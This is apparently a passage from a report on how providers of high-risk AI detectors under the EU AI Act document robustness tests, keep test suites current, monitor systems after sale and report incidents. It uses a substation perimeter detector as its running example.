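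Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system "has been placed on the market", which the Act defines as its first supply on the EU market. If a model is on sale from 2027 to 2032, it is unclear whether the ten years start again with each unit sold. Keeping the documentation until 2042, ten years after the last sale, satisfies either reading.

Buscemi and colleagues place the rule on keeping automatic logs in Article 18, but it is in Article 19. A vendor that relies on their citation could confuse the two retention periods. Test logs belong in the technical file and must be kept for ten years. Logs of the detector's daily operation may be deleted after six months, and the provider only has to keep those under its control. If an investigation begins a year after a break-in, the record of what the detector did during it may be gone. The vendor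 and the power company should agree to keep operating logs for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

### Who assesses the evidence

Article 43(2) assigns most Annex III systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, to internal control. Under the 2024 wording of Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical file, and confirms that its development process and its monitoring after sale match that file. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. The marking on a perimeter detector therefore normally represents the vendor's own judgement.

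Matching faces against a staff database could change this, because the detector would probably become a biometric system. Providers of biometric systems can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Where neither exists, they need a notified body. The notified body's certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, and the provider needs a new assessment to extend it.

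Manufacturers of regulated products follow the procedure in the law for their product. Some of these laws let them assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), manufacturers of products with a high-risk AI system can use that option only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system. The maker of the infusion pump cannot meet this condition until a harmonised standard or common specification covers robustness.

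Under another 2026 amendment, a system that falls under both Annex III and a product law in Section A of Annex I must follow the procedure in the product law. This could affect the perimeter detector, because it contains a ground radar and Section A covers radio equipment. It is unclear whether one radio component brings the whole detector under that procedure, so the vendor should get advice before planning its assessment.

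The Commission can also extend notified-body assessment to critical infrastructure and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III. It would have to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Market surveillance authorities examine evidence after the sale. On a reasoned request, the provider must supply everything needed to demonstrate conformity, along with any logs it controls. Owotogbe and colleagues note that providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An inspector may be the first outsider to read the file, perhaps eight years after the fog trials, when the engineers who ran them have left, so the file should make sense without their help.

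### What a cybersecurity certificate covers

Article 42 gives providers two simpler ways to show that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. One is the EU Cybersecurity Act certificate. The other is Article 42(3), added in 2026, which treats the system as meeting those requirements if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and satisfies the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law.

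The new paragraph is narrower than it looks. According to a recital in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the paragraph repeats an existing rule to make it more visible. Under that rule, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act counts toward the AI Act's requirements only to the extent that the Cyber Resilience Act declaration of conformity covers them. If the perimeter detector's declaration covers signed software updates, passwords and the handling of reported vulnerabilities but not evasion, the vendor still needs its own evidence about heat-hiding blankets and patterned coats. Listing the attacks in Article 15(5) next to the parts of the declaration that cover them would reveal such gaps.

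Neither shortcut covers robustness or accuracy. A certificate might help to show that the radar resists deliberate jamming, but not that it keeps working at −25 °C. The vendor must still test how the system handles fog, failed cameras and lost connections. It must also state the tested level of cybersecurity in the instructions for use, because Article 42(3) covers requirements in Article 15, not those in Article 13.

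Under Article 42(1), if the vendor trains and tests the detector on data that reflects the setting where customers will use it, the system is presumed to meet Article 10(4), which concerns how well data fits that setting. The presumption is about the data, so recordings from real substations can support it even if the detector performs badly on them.

### Two frameworks for checking the evidence

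In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues published a framework that divides the Act's duties into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, with 66 methods for verifying them. Each method is either a control or a test and targets one or more of the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product.

Only 13 of the 66 methods are tests, and five of those concern technical robustness. A vendor could therefore complete most of the framework without running its detector, so a count of completed items would be a poor measure of robustness. The small share of tests is understandable, because many of the Act's duties concern documents and responsibilities.

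The worked example is an AI intrusion detector for the internal networks of vehicles made by the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Engineers ran early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with artificial messages, including manipulated time signals. The published table gives no error rates or pass marks, and many entries describe what the team should do rather than what it found. The example shows how to organise evidence but provides little evidence about the detector itself.

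In the example, the framework proposes letting fleet operators adjust the sensitivity of alerts. This would weaken a claim about performance, and the vendor would then need results for every permitted setting, or at least for misses at the least sensitive setting and false alarms at the most sensitive one. Buscemi and colleagues also treat the detector as high-risk under the Act, which is questionable because vehicle laws are in Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to systems covered by that section.

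In their October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues examined what a robustness audit should include. They found 2,890 records in literature searches, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026, they invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement on a five-point scale. They received 143 responses and kept 128.

About 81% of the ratings for the 43 requirements were "agree" or "strongly agree". Support was 87% for documenting risks, evidence and conclusions, and 72% for the least popular requirement, giving more say to the people most exposed to a failure. Owotogbe and colleagues classed 41 of the requirements as strongly supported, which meant at least 75% agreement and a median rating of at least four.

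The sample makes these figures less convincing. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience in assessing or auditing robustness. Only a third had worked on AI robustness auditing or assessment. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing that an audit should check data quality or involve experts, so it was easy to agree. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the requirements improve real audits, or whether two auditors using them would reach similar conclusions.

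The 586 written comments are more useful. Several respondents objected to treating the presence of a protective measure as proof of robustness. They said an audit should check whether the measure works, under what conditions and with what side effects. For the perimeter detector, the audit would test whether a new fog filter reduces missed detections and whether it delays alarms.

A vendor could use the 2025 framework to look for legal duties it has no evidence for, and the 2026 requirements to look for evidence that lacks a clear claim or stated limits. The vendor would still have to choose and defend its own pass marks.

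### Assurance cases

The Act does not prescribe how to connect hundreds of test results to a conclusion. One option is an assurance case, a structured written argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The main claim might be that the perimeter detector is robust enough for unattended substations. Narrower claims would cover weather, equipment faults and changes over time, each divided until test results or other evidence can support it.

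An assurance case can reveal gaps that a list of passed tests would not show. In the fog example, the fallback starts when visibility drops below 50 metres, so it relies on an instrument that measures visibility. If nobody has tested that instrument, the argument has an unsupported step, even though the detector passed its fog trials.

Critics object that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. An engineer whose job is to argue that the detector is robust will tend to look for supporting results and make excuses for the rest. If most of the misses happened on one night, the engineer might blame a loose cable and exclude that night's results. The finished document could then persuade readers who would have noticed the problem in the raw results. On this view, the vendor should ask its engineers to show how the detector could fail.

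Defenders reply that anyone assessing their own product faces the same temptation, whatever the format. A vendor using a checklist can hide the excluded night completely, but a properly written assurance case must include the reason for leaving it out, so a reviewer can ask for the cable's repair record. The vendor can also require a list of facts that would defeat each claim, and give a second engineer the same records and the task of arguing that the detector is unsafe.

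This reply is convincing only if the reviewer is free to disagree and has time to check. Under internal control, the vendor chooses and pays the reviewer. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend disclosing who selected and funded an auditor, and whether the auditor helped to develop the system. The vendor can also test the review by putting five known flaws into a draft, such as a missing failed trial or a result from the wrong software version. A reviewer who finds only one should not sign off the real case. Even with a good reviewer, the case should use the pass marks the vendor set before testing, since a persuasive argument could otherwise excuse almost any result.

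### What to disclose, and to whom

A complete test file would also help an intruder to plan an attack.

| Information in the file | How an intruder could use it | Who needs the details |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility at which detection collapses | To choose a night | Deployers and authorities |
| Time before a guard takes over from a failed detector | To time a break-in after cutting the power | The site's operator and authorities |
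| Material and posture that defeat the sensors | To prepare an evasion | The vendor's engineers, and authorities on request |
| Copy of the model and records of successful attacks | To rehearse new attacks in private | The vendor's engineers, and auditors under supervision |

The Act does not require the vendor to publish this file. Article 11 describes it as information for authorities and notified bodies, and authorities that obtain it under Article 21 must follow the Act's confidentiality rules. The vendor cannot cite secrecy to withhold information an authority needs to check conformity.

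Instructions for use are harder to protect because every customer receives them, including a saboteur who buys a unit to practise on. Article 13 has no exception for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The vendor should therefore write the instructions assuming that attackers will read them.

That still leaves some choice about how much detail to publish. Thieves already know that fog hides people, so publishing the 50-metre limit gives them little help, and without it the guard would not know when to call a patrol. Naming the exact fabric that hides body heat from the camera would help them more, so the instructions can instead warn that heat-hiding covers raise the miss rate, state by how much, and recommend a fence sensor. Details of a particular site, such as the patrol's twenty-minute journey, belong in a separate document that the power company keeps.

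Too much secrecy can also let a vendor hide a poor product. A public summary could list each claim, the test method, the number of trials and whether the detector passed, while a restricted annex holds the attack recipes and recordings. Auditors could read the annex on the vendor's premises, with a record of who opened which document. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the annex would let an auditor check later that nobody had replaced the annex.

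Owotogbe and colleagues recommend a written access policy that sets out what an auditor can inspect, for how long, and how any restrictions limit the conclusion. If the vendor will not share its attack recordings, for example, the auditor could choose ten attacks at random and watch the vendor rerun them. The auditor should then state in the report that they saw only ten of the attacks.

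## Keeping the suite current

A technical file describes the detector, the attacks and the sites as they were when the vendor ran its tests. The vendor may still be selling the detector five years later, and Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout its lifecycle. Buscemi and colleagues therefore expect monitoring and evaluation to continue after the sale, rather than treating a single certification as enough. The suite also needs upkeep, because a detector that no longer works well can still pass outdated tests.

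### How a suite ages

| What changes | Signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers adopt new methods | Share of recent real attacks that match no test case | 14 of last quarter's 40 confirmed network attacks match none |
| Developers tune the detector to known cases | A widening gap between results on known and hidden cases | The gap grows from one percentage point to six over four releases |
| Test data leaks into the training data | The detector reacts to a marker that exists only in the test data | It raises an alarm at a meaningless symbol |
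| Old cases become too easy | Weak detectors pass as well | A copy with a known defect passes every fog case |

Leakage often happens by accident. For example, someone saves clips of staged intrusions in the same folder as clips that guards have reviewed, and the next retraining uses both. Comparing digital fingerprints finds exact copies, but not cropped or compressed ones.

A marker can help detect leaks of the test set. The vendor adds an odd symbol to a few harmless test clips, labels them as intrusions and leaves them out of the score. If the detector later raises alarms at new harmless clips with the symbol, it has probably trained on the test set. With this labelling, a leak causes false alarms rather than missed intruders. A detector that doesn't raise these alarms may still have trained on the test data, since a model does not memorise every clip.

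A score of 99% can mean that the detector is good or that the suite is easy. Running the suite on an old version of the detector, or on copies with planted defects, will usually show which.

### From an incident to a test case

New cases come mainly from incidents, operators' feedback and threat intelligence (reports on attackers' methods from security companies and government agencies). The vendor needs all three because each has gaps. Incident records omit attacks that nobody noticed. Operators' feedback covers false alarms far more than misses, because guards rarely learn of a miss. Threat reports mostly cover new techniques, even when most thieves still use old ones.

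Suppose a guard finds a cut fence, and video shows a person crossing the snow under a white bedsheet. The detector raised no alarm. During triage, the vendor checks whether the event falls within the detector's intended purpose, how much harm it could cause, and whether the suite already covers it. The suite has cases with heat-hiding blankets, but only on bare ground. An employee makes three trial walks under a sheet and the detector misses two, so the vendor decides to build a full test case.

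The new case consists of 60 walks under a sheet by several people over several snowy nights, the same walks without the sheet, and some harmless white objects such as a loose tarpaulin. It goes through the same validation checks as the rest of the suite. The vendor bases the pass mark on the harm a miss could cause, as it did for the other conditions, and should not relax it because the trial walks went badly.

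Each release of the suite needs a version number. Under one workable scheme, the vendor moves from 2.1 to 3.0 when it changes a metric or pass mark, to 2.2 when it adds or removes cases, and to 2.1.1 when it corrects an error. The change log should record the reason for each change, who approved it and which earlier results it affects. If the vendor keeps the detector's raw score for every case, it can correct a wrong label and recalculate old results without rerunning the detector.

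The vendor can retire a case if it is invalid, duplicates another case, or depends on a protocol the product no longer supports. Age alone is a poor reason, since retraining can make a detector miss attacks it used to catch, and criminals can reuse old attacks. Easy cases can move to a smaller set used only to check whether an update has broken anything. A developer whose detector fails a case should have no say in retiring it. Retired cases that support a claim in the technical file stay in the archive for as long as the file is kept.

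### Replacing the hidden cases

Hidden cases also become less useful over time, because developers learn a little from every result. The vendor could keep 200 hidden cases in four groups of 50. Every six months, the test team would give the oldest group to the developers and add 50 new cases, so each case would stay hidden for two years. The developers would get new failures to work on, and the team could use the 150 remaining cases to compare results from one half-year to the next.

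The team should move all variants of an attack into and out of the hidden portion together, because released variants will reveal those still hidden. It should replace cases early if the developers have seen many results from them. Cases last longer if developers are told only whether the detector passed, but this gives developers less help in fixing a failure.

### Comparing results from different versions

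Suppose the vendor releases a new detector and a harder version of the suite in the same year. Each score below is the share of attacks a detector catches, with both detectors set to the same false-alarm rate.

| | Suite version 1 | Suite version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 94% | 88% |
| New detector | 95% | 91% |

Someone who compares last year's report with this year's sees a fall from 94% to 91% and may conclude that the new detector is worse. In fact it is better on both versions. The fall of three percentage points combines a change of suite with a change of detector:

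91 − 94 = (88 − 94) + (91 − 88) = −6 + 3

The old detector scored 94 on the old suite and 88 on the harder new one, while the new detector scored 95 and 91. Replacing both the detector and the suite therefore lowered the score by three points, from 94 to 91. If the detectors are compared on the new suite, this fall is a six-point drop from the harder cases and a three-point gain from the new detector. If they are compared on the old suite, it is a four-point drop and a one-point gain. Both calculations are correct, so a report should give all four scores.

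The vendor can fill in the table only by running both detectors on both versions of the suite. This takes little work for recorded cases, provided the vendor has kept a working copy of the old detector with its settings. Comparing the results case by case then shows how far to trust the difference. If version 2 has 200 cases, the new detector caught six more attacks than the old one. Suppose they disagreed on ten cases, and only the new detector caught the attack in eight of them. Two equally good detectors would produce a result at least that favourable to the new one about 5% of the time. If they disagreed on 20 cases and only the new one caught the attack in 13, the figure is 13%.

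If the old detector no longer runs, for example because its licence has expired, the vendor can still compare the new detector with it by using an anchor set, a group of test cases that stay unchanged in every version of the suite. The vendor compares the new detector's score on these cases with the old detector's recorded score. The vendor should choose anchors that cover every important condition, and should do so before seeing results. The set also has to be large enough, because in a set of 60 each case is worth 1.7 percentage points, which is too much to measure a one-point improvement.

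Anchors age like any other cases, so some should stay hidden, and the vendor will eventually have to replace the anchors. It can run one detector on both the old and new anchors to link the two sets. Each link adds uncertainty. If each has an independent margin of error of two points, a comparison across four links has a margin of about four (2 × √4). A rising anchor score is also weak evidence of how well a detector catches new attacks, so the pass mark should apply to the current suite.

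A staged walk through fog cannot be an anchor, because nobody can reproduce the same fog. The perimeter vendor therefore has to use recordings, which lose their value when the vendor changes the camera. Before removing the old camera, the vendor should mount the new one beside it and record staged intrusions with both.

### When to retest

| Trigger | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced model | All recorded cases, and live trials if the model is a new type |
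| Changed alarm threshold | Both error rates in every condition |
| New camera, radar or sensor software | Live trials of every condition that affects the sensor |
| New site | A short acceptance test there |
| Drift alarm | Recent known attacks and a newly labelled sample of normal activity |
| New class of attack | The new case, and existing cases that exploit the same weakness |
| Fixed date, such as once a year | The whole suite, including the hidden cases |

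The fixed date covers slow changes that no other trigger catches. A monthly retraining should not require a month of staged intrusions, so the table specifies live trials only when recordings are not enough.

Updates to other companies' products can also affect the detector's performance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital where one company's software scores patients' risk before surgery and another's uses the scores to set alarm levels on the ward. A routine update improves the risk scores for elderly patients, but the ward alarms now receive inputs outside the range their maker tested, and may get worse even though nobody has changed them. A camera maker could cause the same problem for the perimeter detector by changing its video compression. The vendor should ask customers to report such updates before installing them.

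### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 makes much of this work compulsory for high-risk systems. Under the amended text (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*), the provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. The provider also needs a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. That plan should list the retest triggers, the sources of new cases and the people who review them.

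The original Act let the Commission impose a template for the plan, but the European Union removed that power in 2026 to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must now publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin for Annex III systems. A recital describes the template as voluntary. A list of guidelines in preparation on IPEX, an information exchange between EU parliaments, includes one on post-market monitoring and another on substantial modification. A vendor that waits for these guidelines will have little time to arrange data sharing with its customers.

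Providers of Annex III systems probably need not monitor or report until 2 December 2027, although the Act is not clear on this. The 2026 amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so read literally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part.

### Serious incidents and corrective action

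Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the outer limits:

| What happened at the substation | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
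| Another serious incident, such as serious injury or serious damage to property | 15 days |

The vendor's deadline for reporting an incident can start when the deployer, here the power company, becomes aware of it. If the company waits five days to tell the vendor about a badly injured intruder, the vendor may have only ten days left. If saboteurs have destroyed the substation, the deadline may already have passed by then. The contract should require the company to tell the vendor within hours. The vendor can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

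The report goes to a national authority even if the vendor built the detector on its own general-purpose model, because the AI Office's exclusive powers do not cover point 2 of Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), describes this as an exception for biometric systems, but point 2 is about critical infrastructure.

The European Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, so a vendor should check for one before adopting the draft template.

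If a missed detection leads to a death, Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Article 20 also requires immediate corrective action if the detector breaks the Act's rules. The safest order for a provider that wants to retrain the detector quickly is to save an exact copy of the model, threshold and logs, tell the authority, and then install the fix. The provider can also run the new test case on the saved copy to check whether it reproduces the failure.

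An improved suite can create a duty to act. Suppose the old detector, which 300 customers still use, passed version 1 of the suite but fails version 2. The failure gives the vendor a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the detector breaks the Act's rules, since the vendor may have set a stricter pass mark than the law requires. If the vendor concludes that the detector no longer complies, Article 20 applies. If the detector presents a risk to health or safety, the vendor must also investigate the causes immediately (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*).

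This gives vendors a reason not to update their suites, because a vendor that doesn't test for new attacks won't find the failures. Article 72 limits the problem by requiring active monitoring. An authority could ask a vendor why it has not updated its suite in three years even though its customers' incident reports have changed over that time.

### Planned changes and substantial modifications

A fix can also trigger a new conformity assessment if it counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change after the sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. Article 43(4), as reproduced by Springlex, requires the new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current user.

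For the perimeter detector, the rules might work out like this:

| Change | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Monthly retraining on clips from the same sensors, within limits in the original assessment | Planned |
| A threshold adjustment within the range the vendor tested | Planned |
| Retraining that pushes the miss rate for crawling intruders past the documented limit | Substantial modification |
| A new type of radar that the original assessment did not cover | Probably a substantial modification |
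| Matching faces against a staff database | Substantial modification, because the purpose changes |

Article 43(4) has a specific exemption for planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. A model that the vendor retrains in-house and then ships as an update may not be such a system, but the vendor can still rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. In its plan, the vendor should state which parts may change, what data it may use, and which results the new version must achieve before release.

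The hard question is how broad that plan can be. Schnurr, writing for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can choose how much to cover in the initial assessment, and that this affects who has to reassess the system later. It should not be enough for a vendor to declare that it may replace any component as long as the result passes the suite. Legislators wrote in a recital that the provider must have determined and assessed the changes beforehand, and nobody can assess a radar that does not exist yet. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

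Schnurr suggests that the Commission's guidelines should include lists of changes that do and do not count, as existing EU guidance on medical device software does. Draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act offers another model, based on whether a software update opens new routes of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A vendor could add those criteria to its release checklist now.

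In a new assessment, the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules, allows manufacturers to reuse tests and documents for aspects that a modification does not affect. For example, a new radar does not affect the strength of the login system, so the vendor can reuse the login tests. Retraining a detector on snow clips, however, may change how it handles fog, so the vendor should rerun all the recorded cases before deciding that an old result still holds.

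A detector on the market before December 2027 may never have been assessed under the Act, in which case its vendor has no plan of changes to rely on. These older systems lose their exemption from the high-risk duties after "significant changes in their designs", which is worded differently from the test for new systems. A change that would count as planned for a new system may therefore still end an older system's exemption.

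### How often to update

Suppose researchers use AI to find a critical flaw in software that runs many of the world's websites. News of the flaw leaks before most operators have installed the fix, and attackers are exploiting it within five days.

If the network detector's vendor updates its suite every three months, it takes six or seven weeks on average for a new attack to be included. AI can help both attackers and researchers find flaws faster, so a vendor should plan for new attacks that spread well before its next scheduled update.

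Updating the whole suite every week would cause other problems. Test teams would have less time to validate cases, and a wrong label could cause a good detector to fail. Developers would get more chances to pass by luck. Buyers comparing products might find that no two reports used the same version, and inspectors would struggle to tell whether the detector or the test had changed.

Separating urgent cases from the scored suite avoids most of this. Within days of learning about such a flaw, the network vendor can run the attack on an isolated network, check whether the detector notices it, and replay ordinary web traffic to count false alarms. The vendor then publishes the result as a dated, provisional supplement. The case enters the score at the next scheduled release, after full validation. A release every three or six months seems reasonable for the network detector. The perimeter detector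 probably needs only one a year, after the winter, because fog and fence-climbing change slowly. Supplements can cover surprises such as the bedsheet.

### Who pays

If upkeep costs €150,000 a year, a vendor with 300 sites spends €500 per site, while a vendor with ten sites spends €15,000 per site. Frequent updating therefore favours large vendors, which also learn of new attacks sooner because they see more incidents.

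The 2026 amendments help small vendors mainly with paperwork. Under the new Article 63(1), small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies may meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, as long as this doesn't lower the level of protection. The law firm Cooley writes that small mid-caps will also gain flexibility in post-market monitoring, although the amended Article 72 makes no distinction by size. Neither change reduces the cost of field tests such as 60 walks through the snow.

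Small vendors could jointly pay an independent laboratory to maintain a common suite and hold its hidden cases. They would give up some control, and a leak of the hidden cases would spoil the test for all of them. Power companies can contribute incident recordings and let vendors stage intrusions at their substations, which costs them less than building a test site would cost a vendor. A vendor that still cannot afford the upkeep should support fewer sensors and claim fewer operating conditions, so it can keep testing the claims it makes.
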